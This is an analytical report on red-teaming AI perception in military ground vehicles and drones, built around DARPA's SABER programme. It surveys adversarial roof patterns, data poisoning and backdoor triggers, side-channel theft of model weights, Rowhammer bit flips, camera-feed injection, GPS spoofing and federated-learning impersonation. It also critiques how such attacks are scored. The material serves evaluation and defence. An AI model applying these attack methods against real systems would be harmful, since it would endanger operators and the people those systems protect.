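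RAND's confidence in using several types of sensor needs more qualification. Its report says that attacks were limited to one type of sensor at a time, but Shen and colleagues list a 2021 study of objects shaped to escape both cameras and lidar. RAND itself warned that a simple majority vote between sensors can fail. On the Uber car, two of the three sensor systems failed. The benefit also depends on which sensors the vehicle carries. DARPA expects the ground vehicles in SABER to have cameras, lidar, radar and satellite navigation, but the drones will probably have only optical and thermal cameras.

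RAND's conclusion also doesn't cover decoys, though the tests on commercial cars suggest that false objects may succeed where hiding real ones fails. RAND left out attacks that change data inside the defender's network as well, because it reasoned that an intruder who got that far could do more destructive things. It acknowledged that its findings could change as attacks improved.

### DARPA's doubts about laboratory results

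DARPA's criticisms of the research concern access to the model, control over its input, and field conditions. The experiments support some of these criticisms better than others.

The evidence is mixed on how much access to the target model an attacker needs. In a test on small images, RAND cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% with full knowledge of the model and to 18% with almost none. Knowing the model made little difference there, but RAND could alter every pixel directly, which is itself a high level of access. The low success rate on commercial cars doesn't show that lack of knowledge hinders an attacker, because the earlier rates that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also came from attacks designed on substitute models. The attacks on commercial drones are the best evidence that an attacker can succeed without the target's weights, at least at close range.

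RAND's Jeep test strongly supports this criticism about control over the input, because the patches worked much better when the researchers inserted them digitally than when they printed them.

The Jeep test also shows that distance matters. Researchers have paid much less attention to weather. Both stop-sign studies by Wang and colleagues tested real signs only on sunny days, and Shen and colleagues used simulations for their cloudy and rainy tests. DARPA also mentions glare as a problem for a patch in a field.

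The results also add to doubts about DARPA's view that published success rates are an upper bound. One attack did better against a commercial car than against unfamiliar research models, although three runs on one car are a small sample. Redesigning attacks for the whole vehicle produced successes where the original versions had none.

The physical and simulated tests described here also need independent confirmation. Apart from RAND's work and *AD²*, the system-level results come from overlapping teams at the University of California, Irvine. Qi Alfred Chen co-authored the review, both stop-sign studies and the drone study.

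None of these experiments shows an attack on a military system whose operators were trying to prevent it. The drone study comes closest because it used unmodified commercial products outdoors, but the researchers chose the time and place. Whether such attacks work in the field is therefore unproven. The lack of public examples is weak evidence either way, because a military that had used such an attack successfully would have reason to keep it secret, and the victim might blame a missed target on bad light or a poor model.

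SABER could provide more direct evidence. Each nine-month series of exercises starts with a trial in which the red team uses only existing techniques and has no passwords, hidden access or model weights for the target systems. The results would show how far published attacks get under those conditions before anyone improves them. The public may never see these results, since DARPA allowed classified proposals and the findings could be classified too.

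## Using cyber and electronic means to reach an AI component

A red team that starts without passwords or model weights has to find its own way to reach the AI component. It can use cyber and electronic means both to reach the component and to deliver the attack. DARPA's slides for bidders mark eight points on an example pipeline where an attacker could act.

### Eight points of attack

The first two columns of the table follow DARPA's slide. The third is based on the solicitation's description of what physical, cyber and electronic means can do, and the last applies each point to the drone.

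| Point | Where the attacker acts | Vectors that can reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surroundings where developers collect training data | Physical | The enemy paints emblems on lorries before a data-collection flight |
| 2 | The sensors | Electronic, cyber or physical | Interference puts coloured bands across the camera's picture |
| 3 | The feed from the sensors to the data store | Cyber or electronic | An intruder alters video on its way to the database |
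| 4 | The database | Cyber | An intruder relabels lorries |
| 5 | The model itself | Cyber | An intruder changes the detector's weights |
| 6 | The feed to the deployed model | Cyber or electronic | An intruder replaces part of the picture between camera and detector |
| 7 | Wherever an outsider can probe the model | Cyber or physical | The enemy examines a captured drone to recover its model |
| 8 | The scene in front of the deployed model | Physical | A roof pattern hides a lorry |

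Changes at points 1, 3 and 4 have no effect until developers retrain the model on the altered data, which may take months or never happen. Attacks at points 6 and 8 work immediately. A bidder asked whether SABER's defending team was certain to retrain on poisoned data. DARPA gave no guarantee, but said in answer 97 that it would test poisoned data pipelines.

DARPA's wording for point 8 covers backdoor triggers as well as patches. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker has planted in a model, and the trigger is the cue that sets it off. The white emblem in the earlier poisoning example is a trigger. Showing it to the drone has no effect unless the attacker has already corrupted the data or the weights, so a backdoor attack needs at least two steps.

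The solicitation allows for points beyond these eight. None of the eight covers the software and chips that run the model, although DARPA accepts tampering with the model's running environment as a valid attack. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, simulated such an attack, in which malicious code or hardware added a fixed pattern of noise inside the chip that ran the model. Any checks on the input picture could not catch the noise because it was added after them.

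### Access levels

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights. DARPA also lists "hidden-box" access without defining it. Answer 46 uses the term in reply to a bidder's question about "no box", so it presumably means that the attacker can't even query the model. An enemy watching a drone from the ground would usually start at this level.

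An attacker can use one kind of access to gain a more powerful one. Someone who buys the same commercial drone can run black-box experiments on its detector, and someone who steals the detector's weights can run white-box ones. Access to the surrounding software can be just as useful. An intruder who reads the planner's code learns how confident the detector has to be, and for how many frames, before the drone starts to circle. The stop-sign attacks described earlier began to succeed in simulation only after their designers accounted for the car's tracker and braking distance.

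SABER's red team starts without any of this access, but DARPA said in answer 96 that it would provide different amounts of information to study the effect of access. Presumably it will give the team more information in some later trials. Comparing the trials would show how much a successful theft helps an attacker.

Academic studies still tend to assume that the attacker already has access to the AI component. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) designs a fixed camouflage for a car that causes a driverless vehicle behind it to wrongly detect the car cutting in and brake. The attacker either has full knowledge of the victim's perception model or works on a substitute model. The study excludes software intrusion and signal injection, which an attacker could use to gain that knowledge or do without the camouflage.

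### Stealing a model to design a physical attack

A chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the calculation it is doing. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from by-products like these. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used these signals to recover the design of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial chip for neural networks. It reported 99.91% accuracy in identifying the type, size and settings of the models' layers, in tests that included three well-known image networks, but did not recover the weights.

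The study assumes that the attacker has physical access to the device while it runs, knows what software it uses, and can load other models onto it for comparison. An enemy who recovered a crashed drone might get this access if the board still worked and accepted outside software.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) also used electromagnetic emissions, but they recovered the weights themselves. They attacked graphics processors (GPUs) built for small devices. These GPUs are closer to what SABER's red team can expect than the Edge TPU is, since DARPA advised bidders in answer 52 to assume GPU-based hardware and a small discriminative model on the drones. An earlier version of the paper (2023) named drones and autonomous vehicles among the products that put trained models within an adversary's physical reach.

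The attacker can use what the theft reveals to tailor a roof pattern to that detector. Both studies examine the theft itself, so they don't show how much better a pattern based on a stolen model would work in the field. Kurian and colleagues note that an attacker who recovers the model's design and then its weights can build a faithful substitute. The design alone is less useful because the attacker still has to train the substitute on similar data.

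Protecting the chip's calculations from side-channel analysis would block this step, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding such protection to Edge TPUs. Encrypting the stored weights would prevent a thief who copies the drone's memory from reading them, but it might not stop this attack, because the emissions come from the calculation itself.

### Entering a data store to poison a model

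The solicitation gives the example of an intruder who enters a training database and produces a model that performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges.

Developers could break this link by keeping a separate, protected record of every image and label and comparing it with the database before training. The comparison would expose relabelled lorries even if nobody had found the intruder. It would not help at point 1, where the enemy stages the scene, because the record would also contain the staged images.

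In federated learning, each machine trains on its own data and sends only its updated weights to a server, which averages them. There is no central database to enter, but an attacker can try to join the group. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-step attack of this kind. Forged wireless messages first disconnected a drone from the network, and the attacker then joined under its identity with a copied credential. Small computers on a bench, Raspberry Pis and NVIDIA Jetsons, stood in for the drones and trained an image classifier for ten rounds.

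The table gives the classifier's final accuracy with and without the disconnections. With uneven data, some machines held far more examples of certain classes than others.

| Computers | Training data | No attack | Disconnections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | Even | 57.00% | 49.80% |
| Raspberry Pi | Uneven | 55.38% | 39.63% |
| Jetson | Even | 73.40% | 71.10% |
| Jetson | Uneven | 76.27% | 68.41% |

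Uneven data made the attack more damaging because disconnecting one machine could remove most of the examples of a class. A real group of drones would probably have uneven data too, since each flies over different ground. Sabo and colleagues attribute the Jetsons' smaller losses to their greater computing power, but the attack on them was also lighter, disconnecting at most 60% of the machines over three rounds, compared with 80% over four rounds for the Raspberry Pis.

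Disconnection alone causes all of these losses. An impostor could do further damage by sending harmful updates, and the study confirmed that the server would admit an impostor, because it checked only for a valid credential. However, the study assumed that the attacker already had the credential, perhaps from a crashed drone or an insider, so it did not test how hard it is to get one.

The first step uses forged disconnection messages to remove a drone from the group, which leaves a place for an impostor. Protected management frames, a Wi-Fi option that authenticates these messages, would have blocked the forgeries, but the test network did not use them. A second identity check tied to the drone's hardware could keep the impostor out even after a disconnection.

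### Changing the weights in memory

An attacker can try to alter a finished model's weights instead of waiting for it to be retrained. Memory stores bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows, and rapidly accessing one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000.

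One flipped bit can ruin a model by making a single weight far too large. A 16-bit weight has a five-bit exponent, and changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to it. This multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the other numbers in the calculation.

Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. A single flip in the top exponent bit cut their average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08% in the worst of 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were enough for an average loss of over 99%. Two of the four flips they tried were in less important bits and had almost no effect.

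The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with the memory's error correction switched off. The attack caused no bit flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. A drone's computer rarely runs programs from outside users, so a shared server that runs models for many users is a more likely target. Damage this severe would also show up in a basic check of the model.

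Error correction would stop the demonstrated attack, but on the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Small devices often store weights as whole numbers, which are harder to damage this way because they have no exponent to corrupt. *DeepHammer* (2020), an earlier Rowhammer study of 12 network designs, found that damaging such models took several precisely chosen bit flips, and that extra flips elsewhere reduced the harm.

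### Altering what the sensors deliver

Researchers often assume in laboratory attacks that the attacker can set each pixel of the picture. Electromagnetic interference with a camera gives much cruder control, but an intruder on the vehicle's internal network can come close to pixel-level control. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considered an attacker who had already compromised a more exposed computer in the car and used it to reach the network linking the camera to the driver-assistance computer. A tool then inserted false patches into the video to try to make the car's own safety software stop the car. An attack from outside the car would need equipment in the right places along the route.

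Here the break-in lets the attacker rewrite the model's input. The study examined two kinds of passive defence, one that looks for irregular frame numbers and timestamps and another for unnatural colours or motion. It also proposed an active defence, in which the computer changes the camera's settings at random and checks that the pictures change accordingly. If the computer sets the camera to take a darker picture and one patch stays bright, someone has probably tampered with the feed.

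Checks on frame numbers and timestamps would not detect the electromagnetic interference described earlier, so a drone that faces both threats needs a defence against each. The evidence for defences is also weak. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), researchers have validated most defences for drone cameras only on fixed sets of images and in controlled laboratory conditions.

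False navigation signals can also affect a drone through a learned model, rather than through the conventional filter described earlier. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) studied a drone whose navigation policy came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. The spoofer could use only values that the autopilot's spoofing detector would accept, but the experiments found that the attack was still feasible. A stricter detector would leave the spoofer fewer values to choose from, but might also reject more genuine positions.

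### Jamming the operator

A pattern on a lorry's roof can cause errors in a drone's detector while leaving the lorry plainly visible to a person. It works best when the operator can't correct the drone. Jamming the command link prevents that correction without making the detector any less accurate.

Combining jamming with a perception attack can work only if the drone keeps operating after it loses contact. A drone that flies home whenever its link fails avoids the combined attack, but any jammer can end its mission. The drones in DARPA's planned exercise are meant to carry on without direct human control, so a perception attack could still affect them. Requiring a second sensor to confirm detections while the link is down would be a less drastic defense than flying home.

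No published experiment appears to have measured the combined effect of a perception attack and a lost command link. Measuring it would require two trials of the same attack, one with a working link and one without. In answer 64, DARPA said it would judge the red team partly by its effect on a human supervisor's decisions, so SABER could in principle make the comparison.

### The odds of a whole chain

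Suppose an attacker tries to break into the drone's onboard network and alter the pictures that reach its detector. Each probability in the table is invented and is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the attacker gets into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delivery: the altered pictures reach the detector | 0.6 | 0.3 |
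| Model error: the detector misses the lorry | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Mission effect: the drone flies past without circling | 0.4 | 0.084 |

The attack succeeds 8.4% of the time. A laboratory study that fed the altered pictures straight to the detector would report 70%. That figure would be a correct measure of the detector, but the study would have guaranteed access and delivery and would not have tested the attack's effect on the mission.

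Ranking attacks by their laboratory success rates can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a second attack fools the detector only 35% of the time, half as often as the first, but access and delivery each succeed 90% of the time. If the chance of a mission effect is the same, the second attack succeeds 11.3% of the time overall, which is more often than the first.

Most of the experiments described here assume the attacker has already completed the first step, gaining access. Kurian and colleagues already had the device, Sabo and colleagues had the credential, and Lin and colleagues had a program on the victim's GPU. The camera-feed study started with a compromised computer. Nobody can fill in the table by taking a number from each study, because each measured its own step under different conditions. The probability of gaining access to a defended military system is probably the hardest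 number to find, since few organisations would publish it.

**When an extra step helps.** If a failed step ends the attack, adding a step that works with probability s and raises the probability of a later step from p to r is worthwhile only if s × r is greater than p. For example, if jamming the operator would raise the chance of a mission effect, the last term in the chain, from 0.4 to 0.8, the jamming has to work more than half the time. If it works 90% of the time, the last term becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the whole chain succeeds 15.1% of the time. If it works only 40% of the time, the last term falls to 0.32 and the chain to 6.7%, which is worse than not jamming.

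A failed step doesn't always end the attack. If the operator never notices the failed jamming, the mission-effect term stays at 0.4 and the attacker has lost only time and money. If the failure alerts the operator and the term drops to 0.2, jamming has to work more than a third of the time to be worthwhile.

The same rule gives a rough value for stealing a model. In the handwritten-digit experiments, altered digits fooled a network 89.4% of the time when made directly for that kind of network and 40.9% of the time when made on a different one. If a failed theft ended the attack, the theft would have to succeed at least 46% of the time to be worth trying. In RAND's test on small images, attacks made with full knowledge of the model lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points and attacks made with almost no knowledge lowered it by 55, so the threshold is about 85%. But an attacker who fails to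 steal the weights can usually go back to a substitute model, so the theft may be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. A stolen model can also be used to attack every drone that carries the same model.

A combination can gain more when the later term is low to begin with. In the example, a perfect attack on the detector would raise the overall chance from 8.4% to only 12%, while ensuring that every missed detection ruined the mission would raise it to 21%. This attacker would do better to jam the operator or study the planner than to refine the pictures.

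Attacks on several drones may also succeed or fail together. With ten drones and ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 58%. If a single break-in gives access to all ten, and the remaining steps are independent, the chance is about 42%. An average of 0.84 drones fail in either case, but the shared break-in makes it more likely that several fail at once.

### Public demonstrations

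In slides from March 2025, DARPA stated that "no work has coupled physical, adversarial AI, cyber and EW attacks" to create the procedures that an operational red team needs. This claim applies only to work that combines all four kinds of attack, and earlier research had already combined some of them. For example, the camera-feed study from 2024 used network access to deceive a car's vision.

No later public study appears to combine all four either. Of the studies described here, the federated-learning experiment from July 2026 comes closest to a complete chain. It ran a wireless attack and then an impersonation, and measured how the disconnections affected a learned model, but it involved no crafted images, physical deception or flying drones. Sabo and colleagues made a complaint similar to DARPA's, that previous research had mostly treated attacks on the network separately from attacks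 on admission to it.

SABER is the most likely source of a fuller demonstration. BAE Systems' contract covers physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the programme's schedule runs from the award of that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027. Contractors need DARPA's approval to publish even unclassified results (answer 56).

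## Measuring an attack and attributing its effect

In SABER's exercises, the red team may use a break-in, radio interference and a printed pattern against the same vehicle. Specialists measure these attacks in different ways, and none of their usual measures shows which attack would harm the mission most.

### Severity, signal strength and success rates

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much an exploit would compromise the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. The score comes from fixed rules, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4. The basic score doesn't account for what the computer does, so the same flaw gets the same basic score on a drone's flight computer and on a spare laptop, although an organisation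 can adjust the score to its own circumstances. An intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw, in which case CVSS doesn't apply.

Engineers measure jamming by the jamming-to-signal ratio and the range at which a jammer takes effect. Both describe one receiver in one place and don't measure what the drone does next.

For attacks on models, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the wrong answer. The rate depends on whether a trial is a single frame, an object or a whole drive. It can also include failures that would have happened without the attack, as in the stop-sign test described earlier, where the detector often missed an ordinary sign.

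Converting one of these measures into another requires knowing much more about the vehicle. Suppose a jammer achieves 20 dB against the command links of two drones. One flies home whenever its link fails and so loses the mission, while the other carries on alone and may lose nothing. The effect on the mission therefore can't be calculated from the 20 dB alone. Similarly, a severe flaw may be in the flight computer or in the battery charger, and a pattern that fools the detector in 90% of frames may do so only after the drone has started to circle. An evaluator who knew enough to make the conversion could compare the effects on the mission directly.

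### Mission performance as a common scale

Suppose testers send a drone on 20 similar missions under each of four conditions, with these invented results.

| Condition | Specialist's measure | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 16 of 20 |
| Jamming of the command link | 20 dB | 15 of 20 |
| Roof pattern | Fools the detector in 90% of frames | 9 of 20 |
| Exploit of a flaw in the mission software | Severity 9.8 out of 10 | 4 of 20 |

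The loss was twelve missions under the exploit, seven under the pattern and one under the jamming, though the loss of one mission could easily be chance. A commander can compare the three losses because they are all measured in missions.

The comparison holds only for this drone on this mission. Counting missions also misses later harm. For example, stealing a model's weights has no effect on missions that day. Engineers also can't work out from the count what to repair, so they still need the specialists' measures.

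US test policy requires measuring both the model and the whole system. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems also known as DoDM 5000.101, requires test plans to include model metrics such as accuracy, recall and precision (the share of a model's detections that are correct). Testers must also judge operational effectiveness, or how well the whole system does its job in realistic conditions.

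### SABER's two exercises

DARPA chose a mission-level measure for each of SABER's exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives cross-country to a goal, and the measure is its average speed. The blue team, which operates the vehicle, tries to raise the speed while the red team tries to lower it. In the second, drones attempt reconnaissance or strike missions, and the measure is the share they complete.

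The two exercises differ in ways that affect the attacker. The ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths and can light its own way, while the drones rely on ambient light and can approach from any direction. DARPA reasons that methods that work on both should also work on new systems.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In month one, the red team establishes a baseline using existing techniques. It then adds the contractors' new techniques, and DARPA expects the red team's score to be 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

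DARPA originally expected the programme to start in November 2025. The first contracts came in February 2026, including one for $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the programme started that month, the ground-vehicle experiments would fall around the ends of June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from about March to November 2027.

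The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. A prospective bidder assumed this in a question, and DARPA's reply did not correct it (answer 95). Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that, by early 2026, RACER's software could drive off-road without GPS or a route mapped in advance. Jamming GPS alone might therefore hardly slow such a vehicle, but an attack on its perception could slow it.

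### The ARTE score

SABER's programme manager told SIGNAL Media that there was no way to quantify the risks to AI systems in the field. DARPA's proposed measure is AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. It is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0 if the system achieves nothing.
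- T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- C is the cost of generating and delivering the attack, rescaled in the same way.
- θ_P, θ_T and θ_C are weights that reflect how much performance, time and cost matter in the exercise. They add up to 1.

A lower P, T or C shrinks the denominator and raises the score, so the best attack is damaging, quick and cheap.

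For example, attack A is quick and cheap but leaves the vehicle with 70% of its normal speed, while attack B is slow and expensive but leaves it with 20%. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, A's denominator is 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.425, so A scores 2.35. The table gives the other results.

| | P | T | C | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
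| Attack A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 1.69 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.90 | 3.03 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The choice of weights determines which attack scores highest. This is partly intentional, since a unit with an hour to prepare needs a different attack from one with a month. DARPA says the metric should show a range of trade-offs, and that the weights may differ between the two exercises. If they do, scores from the ground vehicle and the drones won't be comparable.

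With the first set of weights, making no attack scores 2.00, which is higher than the score for attack B, even though attack B removes 80% of the vehicle's speed. Making no attack always scores 1/θ_P. An attack scores higher only if its weighted damage, θ_P × (1 − P), is greater than its weighted time and cost, θ_T T + θ_C C. For attack B, the weighted damage is 0.4 and the weighted time and cost total 0.425.

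This result makes sense for an attacker with limited resources, because an attack can take more resources than it is worth. But the owner of the vehicle needs to know that someone can take away 80% of its speed, and an enemy may have far more time and money than the red team.

### Problems with the inputs

DARPA will decide how to rescale time and cost after each baseline experiment. This choice can reverse a ranking as easily as the weights can. If DARPA doubled the maximum time and cost, which are scaled to 1, every T and C would halve. With the first set of weights, attack A would then score 2.58 and attack B 3.20.

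A red team can also reach the 40% target without doing any more damage. Suppose the baseline attack has a P of 0.6 and a T and C of 0.8. With the first set of weights, the denominator is 0.7 and the score is 1.43. If the team halves its time and cost, the denominator falls to 0.5 and the score rises by 40% to 2.00, but the vehicle is no slower than it was under the baseline attack. Saving time and cost is a real improvement for the red team, but anyone who saw only the score might think the vehicle had become easier to disable.

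Research costs and computing resources count towards the score (DARPA's answers 71 and 31), but DARPA doesn't explain how to divide a cost among several uses. The cost per drone of a million-dollar method for stealing weights depends on whether the team uses it on one drone or a thousand. The formula doesn't include stealth, so an attack that the operator notices at once can score the same as one that nobody detects. DARPA plans to experiment with stealth (answer 75).

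The briefing slides contain a more serious inconsistency. They define P as N/B, where B is performance without an attack and N is performance with one, which agrees with the solicitation. But for the drone exercise, a table on the same slide lists N as the mission *failure* rate, so a more damaging attack would raise P instead of lowering it.

Suppose drones complete 80% of their missions normally and 20% under a strong attack. P is 20/80, or 0.25, by the solicitation's definition, and 80/80, or 1, by the table, which uses the failure rate as the numerator. For a useless attack that left the success rate at 80%, P would be 1 by the solicitation's definition and 20/80, or 0.25, by the table. The solicitation's definition would thus give the useless attack a higher score than the strong one.

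The table probably gives the red team's goal by mistake in place of a measurement. The solicitation's version also formally applies, because the solicitation takes precedence over DARPA's websites and attachments where they conflict with it.

A note on the same slide describes 1/ARTE as a proxy for operational security risk, which also seems backwards. 1/ARTE is the denominator in ARTE, and it gets smaller as attacks become quicker, cheaper and more damaging. With the second set of weights, it is 0.33 for attack B and 0.8 for no attack. A measure of risk should be higher for attack B, so ARTE itself would be a better proxy.

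Average speed can mislead testers if they calculate it only over the time the vehicle was moving. For example, an attack that hides ditches from the vehicle's perception might make it drive faster until it falls into one. A vehicle that crashed at 8 m/s would then appear unharmed. Testers could avoid this by dividing progress towards the goal by the full time allowed, and they could report crashes separately.

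### A matched control

ARTE also doesn't show whether the AI caused the loss. Suppose the red team directs interference at a ground vehicle's cameras, and the vehicle's speed falls from 8 to 3 m/s. P is 3/8 whether the interference contained a pattern that made the terrain model see ditches on flat ground, degraded the image so badly that any model would slow down, or disturbed the electronics that control the motors.

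A matched control would help separate these causes. The red team would use the same access, delivery method and disturbance strength as in the attack, but would not design the disturbance to fool the model.

| Attack | Matched control |
|---|---|
| A roof pattern designed to fool the detector | A pattern of the same size and colours, with its parts in random positions |
| False labels on chosen lorries | The same number of false labels, placed at random |
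| Changes to chosen weights | Random changes of the same size to the same number of weights |
| Crafted interference with a camera | Random interference with the same power, duration and antenna |

Suppose the vehicle averages 8 m/s when undisturbed, 6 m/s under the control and 3 m/s under the attack. The attack slows it by 5 m/s. Any disturbance of that strength would slow it by 2 m/s, so the other 3 m/s is specific to the model, meaning it depends on the attack being designed to exploit the model's weaknesses.

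The 2 m/s may also include errors by the model, since random interference can confuse it too. To find out how much of the loss passes through the model, testers could repeat the attack while giving the planner correct terrain labels in place of the model's output. This would be an experimental version of the location test. If the vehicle then averaged 7.5 m/s, 4.5 m/s of the original loss passed through the model and 0.5 did not. Assuming the control has the same side effects as the attack, the 5 m/s divides as follows:

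- 0.5 m/s didn't pass through the model.
- 1.5 m/s came from model errors that any disturbance of that strength would cause.
- 3 m/s came from model errors that depended on the attack's design.

Supplying correct labels in real time would be difficult in unfamiliar country, but feasible on a test course that surveyors had already mapped.

Making the control as strong as the attack is hard because two patterns with the same colours may look different to a camera that blurs fine detail. A control that is too weak makes the attack's design look more important than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by running the control at several strengths to find the one that also slows the vehicle to 3 m/s. If random interference needs 100 times the attack's power to do this, designing the attack against the model gives the attacker a 20 dB advantage for this vehicle on this course.

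The control may do more harm than the attack, as static did in RAND's voice-recognition experiment. Such a result would suggest spending money on a more robust sensor or model before defending against clever adversaries.

DARPA's published plan compares the vehicle with and without an attack, and new techniques with existing ones. It doesn't mention an untargeted control. The main objection to adding one may be the extra test time it would take, since each experiment lasts only about a week.

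### How many runs are enough

The performance of off-road autonomous vehicles varies widely even when nobody attacks them. HS Today's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* describes trials in the Mojave Desert in March 2023, in which driverless vehicles reached about 25 mph but averaged 10 mph over 246 miles. Rocks, bushes and ditches limited their speed, and misjudging one could disable a vehicle.

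The teams completed just over 55 runs in 16 days. At that rate, a week allows about 24 runs, or eight each for the attack, the control and the undisturbed vehicle. If speeds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, the standard error (the typical chance error) in the difference between two eight-run averages is 1.5 × √(2/8), or 0.75 m/s. The 3 m/s gap between the attack and the control is four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

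DARPA's 10% target would be much harder to confirm. For an attack with a P of 0.5, a T and C of 0.2, and the first set of weights, P has to fall to about 0.44 to raise the score by 10% if time and cost stay the same. A vehicle that normally averages 8 m/s would have to slow to 3.5 m/s instead of 4. This difference is smaller than the standard error, so a red team could meet or miss the target by chance.

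Drone missions need more runs because each one gives only a success or a failure. If the true success rates are 80% without an attack and 50% with one, the difference is 30 percentage points. An estimate of that difference from ten missions of each kind has a standard error of about 20 points, which falls to about 10 points with 40 of each kind.

Testers should run the test conditions in random order, because light, dust and tyre tracks change during the day. For poisoning, they should also retrain the model several times. The Department of Defense warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Ten drives with the same poisoned model therefore count as only one test of the poisoning.

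Progress over the nine months will also be difficult to attribute. DARPA hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools can assess systems more effectively than one without them. But by month nine the team will also have practiced against the same vehicle for months, and DARPA expects it to learn from each assessment. DARPA also plans to vary the team's access and make the terrain harder, and it will share feedback with the blue team, which may use it to improve the vehicle. A new undisturbed baseline in every experiment would correct for the terrain, but to isolate the value of the tools, DARPA would need two similarly experienced teams, one with the tools and one without.

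### Attacks in combination

When a red team uses two attack vectors together, their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Testers could check this by measuring a drone's mission success rate with and without a roof pattern, and with and without jamming of the command link.

| | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 90% | 85% |
| Roof pattern | 70% | 30% |

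The jamming alone causes a loss of 5 percentage points, and the pattern alone causes a loss of 20. Together they cause a loss of 60, which is 35 more than the sum, probably because the jamming stops the operator from correcting the detector. These 35 points come from the combination, so dividing them between the electronic-warfare team and the AI team would be arbitrary. This question doesn't arise with ARTE, which applies to the whole red team (answer 67), but for the same reason ARTE can't show which technique was worth the resources it used.

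The size of the extra effect also depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If each of two attacks alone cuts a success rate from 80% to 40%, and together they cut it to 20%, the combined loss of 60 points is less than the sum of the separate losses, 80 points. Measured as a ratio, though, each attack halves the success rate with or without the other. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results.

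Each added attack vector doubles the number of combinations to test. Four vectors (physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic) give 16 combinations. Testing each one eight times would take 128 runs, compared with about 24 in a week at RACER's rate. DARPA says it will use design of experiments, the branch of statistics for choosing which combinations to test. Experimenters often assume that interactions among three or more factors are small, so they can leave out many of the combinations. That assumption fits an AI kill chain poorly, because the chain may work only when every step is present.

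### Failures that would have happened anyway

Even a well-run trial can't establish why a particular mission failed. Suppose drones fail 20% of their missions normally and 50% under attack. If the attack never prevents a failure, 20 of every 50 failures under attack would have happened anyway. The attack caused the other 30, so without further evidence, the chance that it caused a given failure is 60%.

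The figure applies only when the investigator knows that an attack took place. If attacks are rare, most failures in service will have ordinary causes, even if the attacks are very effective. An investigator may be able to find the cause of a single failure from logs, recorded images and a second sensor, but not from the success rates alone.

### Official guidance and public results

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual already requires some testing against attacks on AI. Live fire evaluation, which covers how well a system survives enemy action and how lethal it is, must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the extra ways a system can be attacked through its data, model and sensing.

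The manual specifies which attacks to include in tests but provides no tools or worked procedures for carrying them out in the field. Three months later, DARPA said that these were missing and that the department had no equivalent for AI of its cybersecurity testing. The manual also gives no method for separating a model's contribution to a failed mission from other causes.

The manual requires testing the model as part of the complete system, but testing it alone is optional. Testers also need an independent dataset that the developers never see, with kinds of examples that were absent from training. This makes it harder for someone who has corrupted the developers' data to corrupt the test as well, but the test could still miss a hidden trigger such as the white emblem.

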